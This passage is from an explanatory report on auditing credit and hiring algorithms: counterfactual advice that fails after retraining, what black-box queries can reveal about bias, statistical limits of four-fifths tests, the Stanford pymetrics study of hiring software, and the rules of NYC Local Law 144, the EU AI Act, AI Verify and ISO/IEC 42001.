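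Participants wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds for when to act. They lacked reliable outcomes to check predictions against and found it difficult to detect drift or track performance over long periods. Some didn't know "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

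Rao and colleagues document these problems but don't measure how common they are or recommend thresholds. A lender can make some progress on its own by running its monitoring on last year's data to see how many alerts it would have raised and which would have mattered. It can also decide before deployment who will investigate alerts and what will replace the model if it has to be withdrawn.

### Advice that fails after retraining

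Lenders often respond to drift by retraining the model, which can invalidate explanations that applicants have already acted on. The lender told the refused applicant with $40,000 and 2 years in the job that an income of $60,000 would be enough. Suppose the applicant gets the raise and the job history on file stays at 2 years, but the lender has meanwhile retrained the model and raised the cut-off from 8 to 8.2. The applicant's total is now 8, so the new model refuses them again.

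Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and, for each network, generated advice for up to 250 people who received unfavourable predictions. They then tested the same advice on 200 altered versions of that network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The kinds of change included new training data, different random starting points, different network designs and small random changes to the parameters.

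The results for HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit, are the most relevant to a lender. The table averages over all eight kinds of change. Wachter is an ordinary counterfactual search, and the nearest-neighbour method returns a real case that received the favourable decision. The other methods try to find advice that will still work after the model changes.

| Method | Advice that still worked | Average distance |
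|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Nearly half of the ordinary advice failed on the altered models, although those models mostly agreed with the originals. Across the four datasets, retraining on a random resample of the data changed only 4.92% of predictions, and small parameter changes altered 0.95%. Advice is much more fragile than predictions because an ordinary search is designed to stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary can reverse the decision.

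Most of the reliable methods require people to change about twice as much as Wachter does. APΔS seems to be an exception, since its advice on HELOC required smaller changes than Wachter's and was much more durable, though its guarantee covers only small changes to the model's parameters. On breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the model was retrained from a new random starting point. A lender therefore has to test advice against the kind of update it plans to make.

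Even the figures for RobX may be too optimistic for a lender that retrains because of drift. Kostrzewa and Zięba drew all their training data from the original datasets, so none of the new models was trained on data from a changed population. Once the employer has closed, a sensible new model might reject many people whom the old one would have approved by a wide margin. The benchmark also doesn't account for inputs people can't change or the time they need to act on advice.

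The lender could add a safety margin by advising the applicant to reach $65,000, which would still be enough at a cut-off of 8.2 but would require another $5,000 of income. It could also honour its advice until a stated expiry date, so that the lender rather than the applicant bears the risk of retraining. If the lender adds a margin, its audit should still record the applicant's distance as 2, not 2.5, because the current boundary has not moved.

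## What an auditor can infer from queries alone

An outside auditor may have only black-box access to a lender's model. Unlike the lender, the auditor then can't look up the cut-off, the training data or last month's decisions, and must draw every conclusion about the model from a limited number of queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses which conclusions queries can support and how many queries they take.

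### Which properties queries can reveal

Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that make the same decision on every input also have the property to the same degree. If two models could agree on every input and still differ in the property, an auditor could not distinguish them with any number of queries.

The lender could replace its rule with a huge neural network that makes the same decisions. The refusal rates for men and women on a given file would not change, and neither would any applicant's distance from the decision boundary. These properties are testable, and so are exact versions of Certifai's robustness and burden scores, provided the auditor fixes the dataset, the distance measure and the constraints. But the model's size would change, and the explainability score of Huertas Celdran and colleagues depends partly on a model's type and size, so an auditor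 can't compute it from queries. An auditor also can't learn from queries what the developers trained a model to predict, and so couldn't have discovered that way that the hospital algorithm's risk scores were forecasts of cost.

Yadav and colleagues study feature sensitivity, which is the share of pairs that get different decisions among all pairs of records that differ only in one input, such as sex. This turns the earlier test of changing only the protected attribute into a rate.

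The guarantee has two parts. The auditor chooses a small share ε and a small probability of error δ, and then:

- if more than a share ε of pairs get different decisions, the auditor reports that the model uses the input, with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if no pair does, the auditor always reports that it doesn't.

There is no guarantee for shares between 0 and ε, so a report that the model doesn't use sex means that it uses sex rarely or not at all.

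### Testing random pairs

The simplest method works for any model. The auditor draws pairs at random and stops at the first one with different decisions, which proves that the model uses the input. If a share ε of pairs would get different decisions, the chance that n random pairs all miss them is:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If changing an applicant's sex would change 1% of decisions, the chance of finding no changed decision in 299 randomly sampled pairs of applications that differ only in sex is just under 5%. An auditor who tests 299 such pairs and finds no changed decision can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, the decision could still depend on sex for almost 1,000 people. As a rule of thumb, supporting a rate below ε takes about 3 ÷ ε pairs, so a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pairs.

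The lender's rule might, for example, include a small bonus for men:

approve if x + y + 0.1m ≥ 8

Here m is 1 for men and 0 for women, so a man needs $1,000 less income than a woman with the same job history. Only women whose totals lie between 7.9 and 8 would get a different decision as men. If totals range evenly from 0 to 20, that is 0.5% of pairs, and a test of 299 random pairs would miss the bonus 22% of the time. The rate describes only the population from which the auditor draws. If the auditor's file contained only applicants with totals above 12, no number of pairs would reveal the bonus.

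Choosing the queries helps the auditor find a record whose decision changes with sex. The auditor can fix the job history at 2 years and look for the income at which the model starts to approve women, halving the interval each time. The model refuses women at $40,000, $50,000, $55,000, $57,500, $58,750 and $59,375, and approves them at $60,000. With the eighth query, the auditor changes the sex on the $59,375 record and gets an approval.

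It works so quickly because this bonus is the same everywhere along the boundary. Another model might treat men and women alike at 2 years and differently at 10. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that the number of queries has to grow with the complexity of the models being considered, even if the auditor uses earlier answers to choose each query. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. For the 299 pairs, the assumption is random sampling, and the conclusion is about a rate, not every possible applicant.

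### When one counterfactual is enough

Yadav and colleagues prove that a single query is enough to tell whether a linear model uses an input, if the answer includes the exact nearest counterfactual explanation. A linear model has a flat boundary, so the shortest path from the query to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The model's weights determine that direction, so each input changes between the query and the counterfactual in proportion to its weight. The inputs that change are therefore exactly those with nonzero weights, which are the ones the model uses.

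For a woman with $40,000 and 2 years, the nearest point on the boundary of the rule with the bonus is 0.995 units higher in income, 0.995 higher in years and 0.0995 higher in m, the variable for sex. These changes are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.1, the same as the weights. The auditor can therefore tell that the model uses sex, and how heavily relative to income and years, without finding the cut-off.

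The theorem depends on several conditions:

- **The model is linear.** A curved boundary faces different directions in different places, so one counterfactual describes only the nearest part of it.
- **Distance is Euclidean,** meaning that it follows a straight line.
- **The answers are truthful,** so both the decision and the explanation come from the model under audit.
- **Inputs can take any value.** The counterfactual above has a sex of 0.0995. If the search allows only 0 and 1, changing the woman's sex puts the boundary at a distance of 1.67, while leaving it alone gives 1.41. The nearest counterfactual then leaves sex unchanged, although the model uses it.

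Certifai doesn't meet the second condition. For numerical inputs, Sharma and colleagues use the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes. The smallest change that closes a gap is then made entirely to the input with the largest weight per unit of distance. In the rule with the bonus, one unit of income or job history closes the gap by 1, while one unit of sex closes it by only 0.1. The refused woman's explanation will therefore involve income, job history or both, but never sex. The same is true for every other applicant, so even thousands of these explanations wouldn't reveal the bonus.

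An auditor could find the bonus by comparing distances. The woman is at an L1 distance of 2 from approval, and a man with the same record is at 1.9. Two exact searches would be enough to reveal this difference, even though the model refuses both people and neither explanation changes their sex. But a genetic search could easily miss the minimum by more than 0.1, so such a small difference in a Certifai report might be a search error.

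Which inputs a counterfactual explanation changes can depend on how distance is measured. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which introduced these explanations, gives an example using a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Each explanation shows how a student's inputs would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. With squared distances, scaled by the spread of each input, the explanations changed the earlier grades of all five students shown. With scaled L1 distances, the explanations for the same network didn't change anyone's earlier grades, but they changed race for the two Black students and not for the three white students. The paper therefore warns against treating an unchanged protected attribute as evidence that it was irrelevant.

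A counterfactual that changes a protected attribute is much stronger evidence, and the auditor can check it. If a counterfactual turns a woman's refusal into an approval by changing both her sex and her income, the auditor can restore her sex, keep the new income and query the model again. If the decision goes back to a refusal, two records that differ only in sex have received different decisions, which proves that the model uses sex. The proof holds however far the counterfactual is from the original record and however poor the search that found it.

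### What an explanation costs

The theorem counts the explanation as part of the answer to one query, but an auditor who has to find the counterfactual needs many more queries. Certifai's search made roughly 150,000 predictions for one person in the diabetes experiment. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Sharma and colleagues used 30,000 candidates and 1,000 generations, or up to 30 million predictions per image. An auditor who used 150,000 predictions on random pairs could test 75,000 pairs and, if no decision changed, would have evidence that decisions change in fewer than about 1 in 25,000 pairs. If the auditor only wants to check whether a model uses sex, that is probably a better use of the queries than a single L1 explanation.

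If the lender supplies a counterfactual explanation, the auditor still has to check that no closer counterfactual exists. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling points within the stated distance, which may find a closer one but can't rule one out. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that even basic consistency checks on supplied explanations can take an impractically large number of queries, particularly when the model has many inputs.

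Other kinds of explanation save fewer queries. An anchor is a region around a case within which the decision stays the same, and a decision tree can return the series of tests that led to its answer. The table gives the worst case for each method, where d is the number of inputs.

| Model | What each answer includes | Queries needed at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Decision | About (1 ÷ ε) × ln(1 ÷ δ) random pairs |
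| Linear | Decision and nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear | Decision and anchor | Grows roughly with d × log(1 ÷ ε) |
| Decision tree | Decision and path through the tree | Grows with the number of nodes |

An auditor can need far fewer queries than the worst case. On the Adult data, Yadav and colleagues trained a tree with 188 nodes, three of which used sex. Their auditor found one of the three after 11 queries on average, compared with 248 for random testing. For a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit default data, it took 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing. But all of these trees used the input the auditor was looking for. To conclude that a tree doesn't use sex, the auditor would have to check every path.

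### When a difference between groups is only chance

Comparing groups adds another source of error, because the auditor sees only a sample of the people the model will be used on. The four-fifths rule, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the dominant American legal test for adverse impact, requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a lender approves 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

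The difference is nevertheless well within chance. Its standard error is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.054

This is larger than the difference of 0.05. A 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.41 to 1.38, so the data are compatible with both severe discrimination against women and a clear advantage for them. If the lender approved both groups at 17.5%, more than 40% of audits of this size would still find one group's approval rate below four fifths of the other's.

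With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.62 and 0.91. The auditor can then conclude that the rates differ, but would need about 9,000 people in each group to conclude that the ratio is below 0.8. The auditor can query the model about any number of invented applicants, but needs real ones to learn how it treats the people who apply.

A group can be too small for an auditor to tell whether a model treats it differently. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, before they count as evidence. If a lender refuses 80% of all applicants, even 13 refusals out of 13 in one group wouldn't be significant at the 5% level, since this would happen by chance 5.5% of the time.

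Intervals also show which verdicts could change for other reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval included the criterion of 0.05, 6 changed with the settings, while none of the other 43 did.

What an auditor should report in an unclear case depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare assigning that burden to setting a legal presumption, and point out that a test can reject a presumption but can't confirm one. If a lender approves 15 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another, the figures are not enough to show either a violation or compliance, so the lender passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes a violation.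 Presuming compliance also gives a company a reason to hand over as little data as possible. New York City's law on hiring tools requires statistically significant audits without specifying which presumption applies.

A third verdict, "inconclusive", would often be more accurate. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) allows it in a sequential test of whether a gap exceeds 5 percentage points. With a gap of 17 points in approval rates on the Adult data, the test took 191 decisions on average. With a gap of 9 points on Californian census data, it took 2,349, and a quarter of the runs were still undecided after 4,000. For a gap of 7.5 points in true positive rates on Adult, 80% of the runs were inconclusive. According to *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026), most methods report the uncertainty without indicating whether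 an organisation should fix the model, keep monitoring it or collect more data.

### What further access adds

Access to a model's internals does little to help an auditor estimate a gap between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to estimate the fairness gaps of 1,650 small classifiers from between 4 and 100 queries. When these networks were reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The classifiers had only five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a lender's model.

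Pitsiorlas and colleagues found a larger benefit from seeing logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities and decisions. On the Californian data, logits reduced the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708. But the test then compares average logits instead of approval rates and uses a different threshold, so it needs fewer queries partly because it measures something different. For true positive rates on the same data, the logit test was usually inconclusive where the test on decisions was correct.

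Other questions do require more than outputs:

| Access | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether a simple model uses an input; faster searches for small changes that reverse a decision | Whether the input stands in for race or sex |
| Training data | Which groups have few cases; how postcode and race are related | How the finished model behaves |
| Documentation | The target, the developers' reasons and their own test results | Whether the model works as described |
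| Decision process | How staff use the model's output | How the model reaches that output |

An auditor who had the weights of the lender's linear rule could see the bonus for men without querying the model. The hospital algorithm's documentation would have shown that it predicted costs. An auditor can infer less from training data alone because, as Cen and Alur note, developers can train many different models on the same data.

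Casper and colleagues argue that thorough audits need more than queries, including access to a model's weights and documentation. With the weights, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input will affect the output most, and so find rare failures that ordinary test cases miss. Documentation helps the auditor choose tests and trace faults to their source. Much of their evidence comes from image and language models, which have far more possible inputs than a model that scores loan applications.

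Companies object that wider access could expose trade secrets and personal data. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do, or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. These measures reduce the risk but cost money, and the interfaces still need research. The objection also applies to some forms of limited access, because the counterfactual that shows an auditor whether a linear model uses sex also reveals the relative weights of all its other inputs. Yadav and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs might eventually let a company show that its model has a given property without revealing the model.

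Cen and Alur favour black-box access as the minimum, with more access where the audit's purpose requires it. Auditors can apply the same black-box test to different kinds of model and repeat it after every update, often without specialist knowledge of how the model works. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access when the law concerns selection rates, as long as the auditor knows who applies. The auditor would also need documents if the law depended on the company's intentions.

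The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. A lender that claims to approve men and women at similar rates should supply its decisions on enough real applicants. A lender that claims never to use an applicant's sex should let the auditor inspect the model's inputs and, if the model is simple enough, its weights. In either case, a passing result applies to the deployed model only if that model behaves like the audited one, which it may not.

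Even an accurate audit of a model may miss what happens to applicants afterwards. A lender's model might recommend refusing 40% of men and 40% of women, while loan officers overturn a quarter of the men's refusals and none of the women's. The lender would then refuse 30% of men and 40% of women, but no query to the model would show the difference. New York's rules on hiring tools leave open whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process.

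## What a passed audit certifies

An employer that says its hiring software "passed a bias audit" could mean several things. Suppose the software recommends 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women for interview. An auditor who reports that the women's rate is 76% of the men's is reporting a measurement, and claims only to have counted correctly in the file described. Anyone with the same file can check the count.

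If the auditor calls a result of 76% a failure because it is below 80%, the report contains a pass mark as well as a measurement. Whoever chose 80% should be able to explain why a lower figure isn't good enough for this purpose, because an accurate count doesn't justify the threshold.

An attestation is a signed conclusion by a named party that a system meets stated criteria. The signatory vouches that they examined enough evidence, and risks their reputation or a lawsuit if the conclusion is wrong. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies this kind of audit to New York City's hiring law. The framework's criteria cover a company's governance and risk assessment as well as differences between groups, although the law requires only the comparison of groups. Two auditors could sign reports under the same law after examining quite different things.

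A court or regulator makes a legal finding when it decides whether someone broke a particular law. The same figures can lead to different findings, because an employer may or may not be able to show that the job requires what the software tests.

Certifai's trust index measures a model but does not certify it, despite the product's name. ComplAI's release check adds a pass mark, but the company that built the model sets that mark, and no outside party signs the result.

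### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use such software for hiring or promotion have needed an audit no more than a year old. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) reproduces the city's detailed rule. The central figure is the impact ratio:

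impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor calculates the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For the software in the example, the women's ratio is 0.76. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 has still met the requirement to hold an audit, though that figure gives rejected applicants useful evidence for a claim under other laws.

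When a tool gives candidates a score instead of a recommendation, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If 20 of the men score above 90 and none of the women score above 70, an employer that interviews the 20 highest scorers will interview only men. Filippi and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Holistic AI, found that the measure could fail in a similar way on real recruitment data. An auditor could avoid the problem by using the employer's actual cut-off.

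The rule also lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give that category's size, its selection rate, and the auditor's reason for excluding it. People whose sex or race is unknown don't count towards the ratios, but the auditor has to report how many there are.

Under the rule, an auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in its vendor or in an employer that uses it. A developer who scans their own model with Certifai would therefore not qualify. The scan's counterfactual scores also couldn't replace the selection rates that the rule requires. Cen and Alur point out that the rules still leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

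The rule implementing New York City's AI hiring law requires instructions for how candidates can request an alternative selection process, but it explicitly does not oblige the employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests candidates get more than this when it describes a right to "opt out" by making such a request.

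### Compliance and enforcement

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, bad as they look. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and a manager's opinion equal weight can decide that it isn't covered, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

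The official review of enforcement is more damaging because it covered employers that had published audits. According to DLA Piper, the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

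The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and each violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive in its enforcement generally, under a commissioner who took office early that year. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Employers' published audits may get closer scrutiny in future, but during the law's first two years, the lack of a complaint from the city was very weak evidence that an audit was sound.

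### What the Stanford study found

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data that few outside researchers get. The hiring-software company pymetrics provided records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models recommended the 58.2% of applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

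Bommasani and colleagues flagged a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, and the difference was statistically significant. Across all positions pooled together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90 (52.5 ÷ 58.3), which agrees with the company's own earlier research.

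When they analysed each position separately, the picture changed:

| Group | Positions with enough data | Flagged before correction for repeated testing | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. About 82 positions remain flagged for Black applicants. Most of these are unlikely to be due to chance, because the same procedure flagged hardly any positions for white applicants.

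The flagged positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers, mistakenly gives the 25.87% figure as a share of applicants rather than applications.

These failures were also large. If the models had recommended Black applicants to the flagged positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have been recommended, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives 29,320 more recommendations out of 115,317 applications, a gap of about 25 points.

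The study covers only one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads résumés. About 60% of applicants did not give their race. Bommasani and colleagues think their counts understate the problem because they had to leave out positions with too little data, but the rates could be wrong in either direction if applicants who disclosed their race differ from those who didn't. The study also had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so it can't show whether an employer could justify a particular gap.

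These tools had passed the four-fifths rule on pooled data. Readers might conclude from Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that they had passed an audit under New York's law, but the data end before the law took effect, and the law has no pass mark. The tools' developer had also tried to remove bias from each model before release. External researchers inspected seven of the models in a study funded by pymetrics and confirmed that their training included a constraint for this purpose. The disparities for particular jobs remained despite these efforts.

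### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, for white applicants |
| Bank | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, for Black applicants |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures are equal. Sarah Bana told Dunham that she and her co-authors found roughly this pattern in the study.

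The study's own figures suggest that dilution probably matters more than opposite gaps cancelling out. If cancellation were the main cause, many positions should have been flagged for disadvantaging white applicants, and very few were. Suppose ten jobs each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. Nine of them recommend 60 from each group, and the tenth recommends 60 white applicants but only 30 Black ones. The tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.50, but the pooled rates are 57% and 60%, for a ratio of 0.95, even though no job favours Black applicants.

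Grouping jobs into broad occupations can still hide low impact ratios for individual positions. In the Stanford data, nearly all occupational groups had ratios above 0.8, even when some positions within them fell well below that. The exception was architecture and engineering, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap between men and women that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a model recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, men and women alike. If 90 of 100 men apply for the first job, 90 of 100 women apply for the second, and the rest apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 74% for men and 26% for women. People misread the Berkeley admissions figures for much the same reason.

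New York City's rule allows an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's worked example as merging all the data into one table, without separating positions or even employers. On that reading, an employer could publish an impact ratio that mostly describes other companies' applicants.

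The recommended method of calculating the ratio for each position is the better default, but it makes samples smaller and increases sampling error. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data on Black applicants to test. An audit should therefore publish both per-position and pooled figures and say how many positions it couldn't test.

The same problem affects Certifai's burden. If refused Black applicants were further from approval at the bank and closer at the warehouse, a burden averaged over both jobs could be equal for the two groups. Testing whether a decision flips when the protected attribute is changed would do no better. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes running this test on every decision, ranking the ones that flip by how far the score moved, and reporting the results beside the ordinary impact ratios. The impact ratios revealed the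 gaps in the pymetrics models, but the test would have flipped no decisions, because the models scored only how people played the games.

### People rejected by every model

An audit of one tool at one employer also can't show what happens to people who apply elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of those who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics were rejected for all four. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data, about 3% would be. A more careful baseline that used each position's actual rejection rate was also consistently below what they observed.

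This could happen partly because the company stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a poor session also counted against the applicant when they applied for other jobs in that period. In rare cases, different employers used the same model. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, rejections by different employers were close to independent.

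The result doesn't show that the models were wrong about anyone. Someone rejected for four similar jobs may be a poor fit for all of them. To explore this, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, including many for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, but an applicant who picked positions from a realistic range would need about 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

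### The four-fifths rule after June 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.8 was never in itself a finding of discrimination. According to an account on Mondaq, the guidelines require an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact to formally study whether the procedure relates to the job.

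The federal government now rejects these guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they press employers to take race into account. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, has proposed rescinding them. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

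Employers can still be liable for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and New York's requirement to publish impact ratios doesn't depend on the federal guidelines. The experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep analysing their selection rates.

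The dispute shows why a measurement and a legal finding need separate names. The National Law Review describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method that can also provide evidence in cases about intentional discrimination. An impact ratio of 0.67 is the same number before and after June 2026, but federal agencies will respond to it differently.

The courts have yet to settle who is legally responsible for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after being turned down for more than 100 positions at companies that used its products. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law. That ruling is about who can be sued, not whether the software discriminated. Bana thinks the hiring firm is legally exposed, which would make it risky for an employer to rely on a vendor's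 audit without reading it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It classes software for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover both the hiring tools and the lender's model. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must examine its data for possible biases and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or what level is appropriate.

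The provider must record its tests in technical documentation. This must include the metrics it used for robustness and potentially discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider could include a CERScore or a burden comparison, but the Act does not require them or treat them as sufficient. If a regulator asked why a burden score of 85 was adequate, the provider would have to defend the distance measure, the dataset and the search.

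Before selling the system, the provider checks it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. For recruitment and credit systems, no outside auditor takes part. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it. The CE mark on such a system is therefore the provider's own attestation. A false declaration has legal consequences, but the mark does not show that an independent body tested the model for bias.

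The provider's duties continue after the sale. It must have a post-market monitoring plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The lender would still face the practical problems that NIST AI 800-4 documents, such as missing outcomes and unclear thresholds for action.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Bommasani and colleagues give the start date as 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed it. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that governments should use the delay to improve the content of the assessments.

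European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act, including a draft on managing bias, prEN 18283. If the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it can presume that they meet the requirements it covers. A draft gives no such protection, so until a standard is listed, a company that claims its fairness score "complies with the AI Act" is giving its own interpretation of the law.

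### AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with free software, in 2022. It combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. The company runs the tests on its own system and gets a report that it can show to customers. AI Verify doesn't set an ethical standard that systems must meet, and it doesn't guarantee that a system is free of bias.

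AI Verify's robustness test is the closest to Certifai's among the regimes discussed here. It uses a boundary attack, which starts from an input with a different prediction and moves it step by step towards the original. AI Verify then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered data, whereas Certifai averages the distances between the original and altered inputs.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting problems. An outside certification body checks whether the organisation has such a system and follows it. The lender could hold this certificate while its model refused women far more often than men, provided it had a working process for assessing and dealing with that risk. Two certified lenders could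 also choose different fairness tests.

| Regime | What it asks for | Pass mark for the model | Who vouches | Counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | None | Independent auditor | Can't replace the ratios |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Evidence on data, bias, accuracy and robustness; monitoring | No number in the Act | For hiring and credit, the provider | Could support the documentation |
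| AI Verify | Process questions and technical tests | None | The company that runs it | Similar search, different score |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits | None | Certification body | The organisation may choose to use them |

None of the four regimes requires a counterfactual score, so a vendor can't cite any of them as official endorsement of a trust index. But the omission isn't evidence against the scores, since lawmakers tend to choose metrics they can define in a sentence.

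### Whether toolkits change practice

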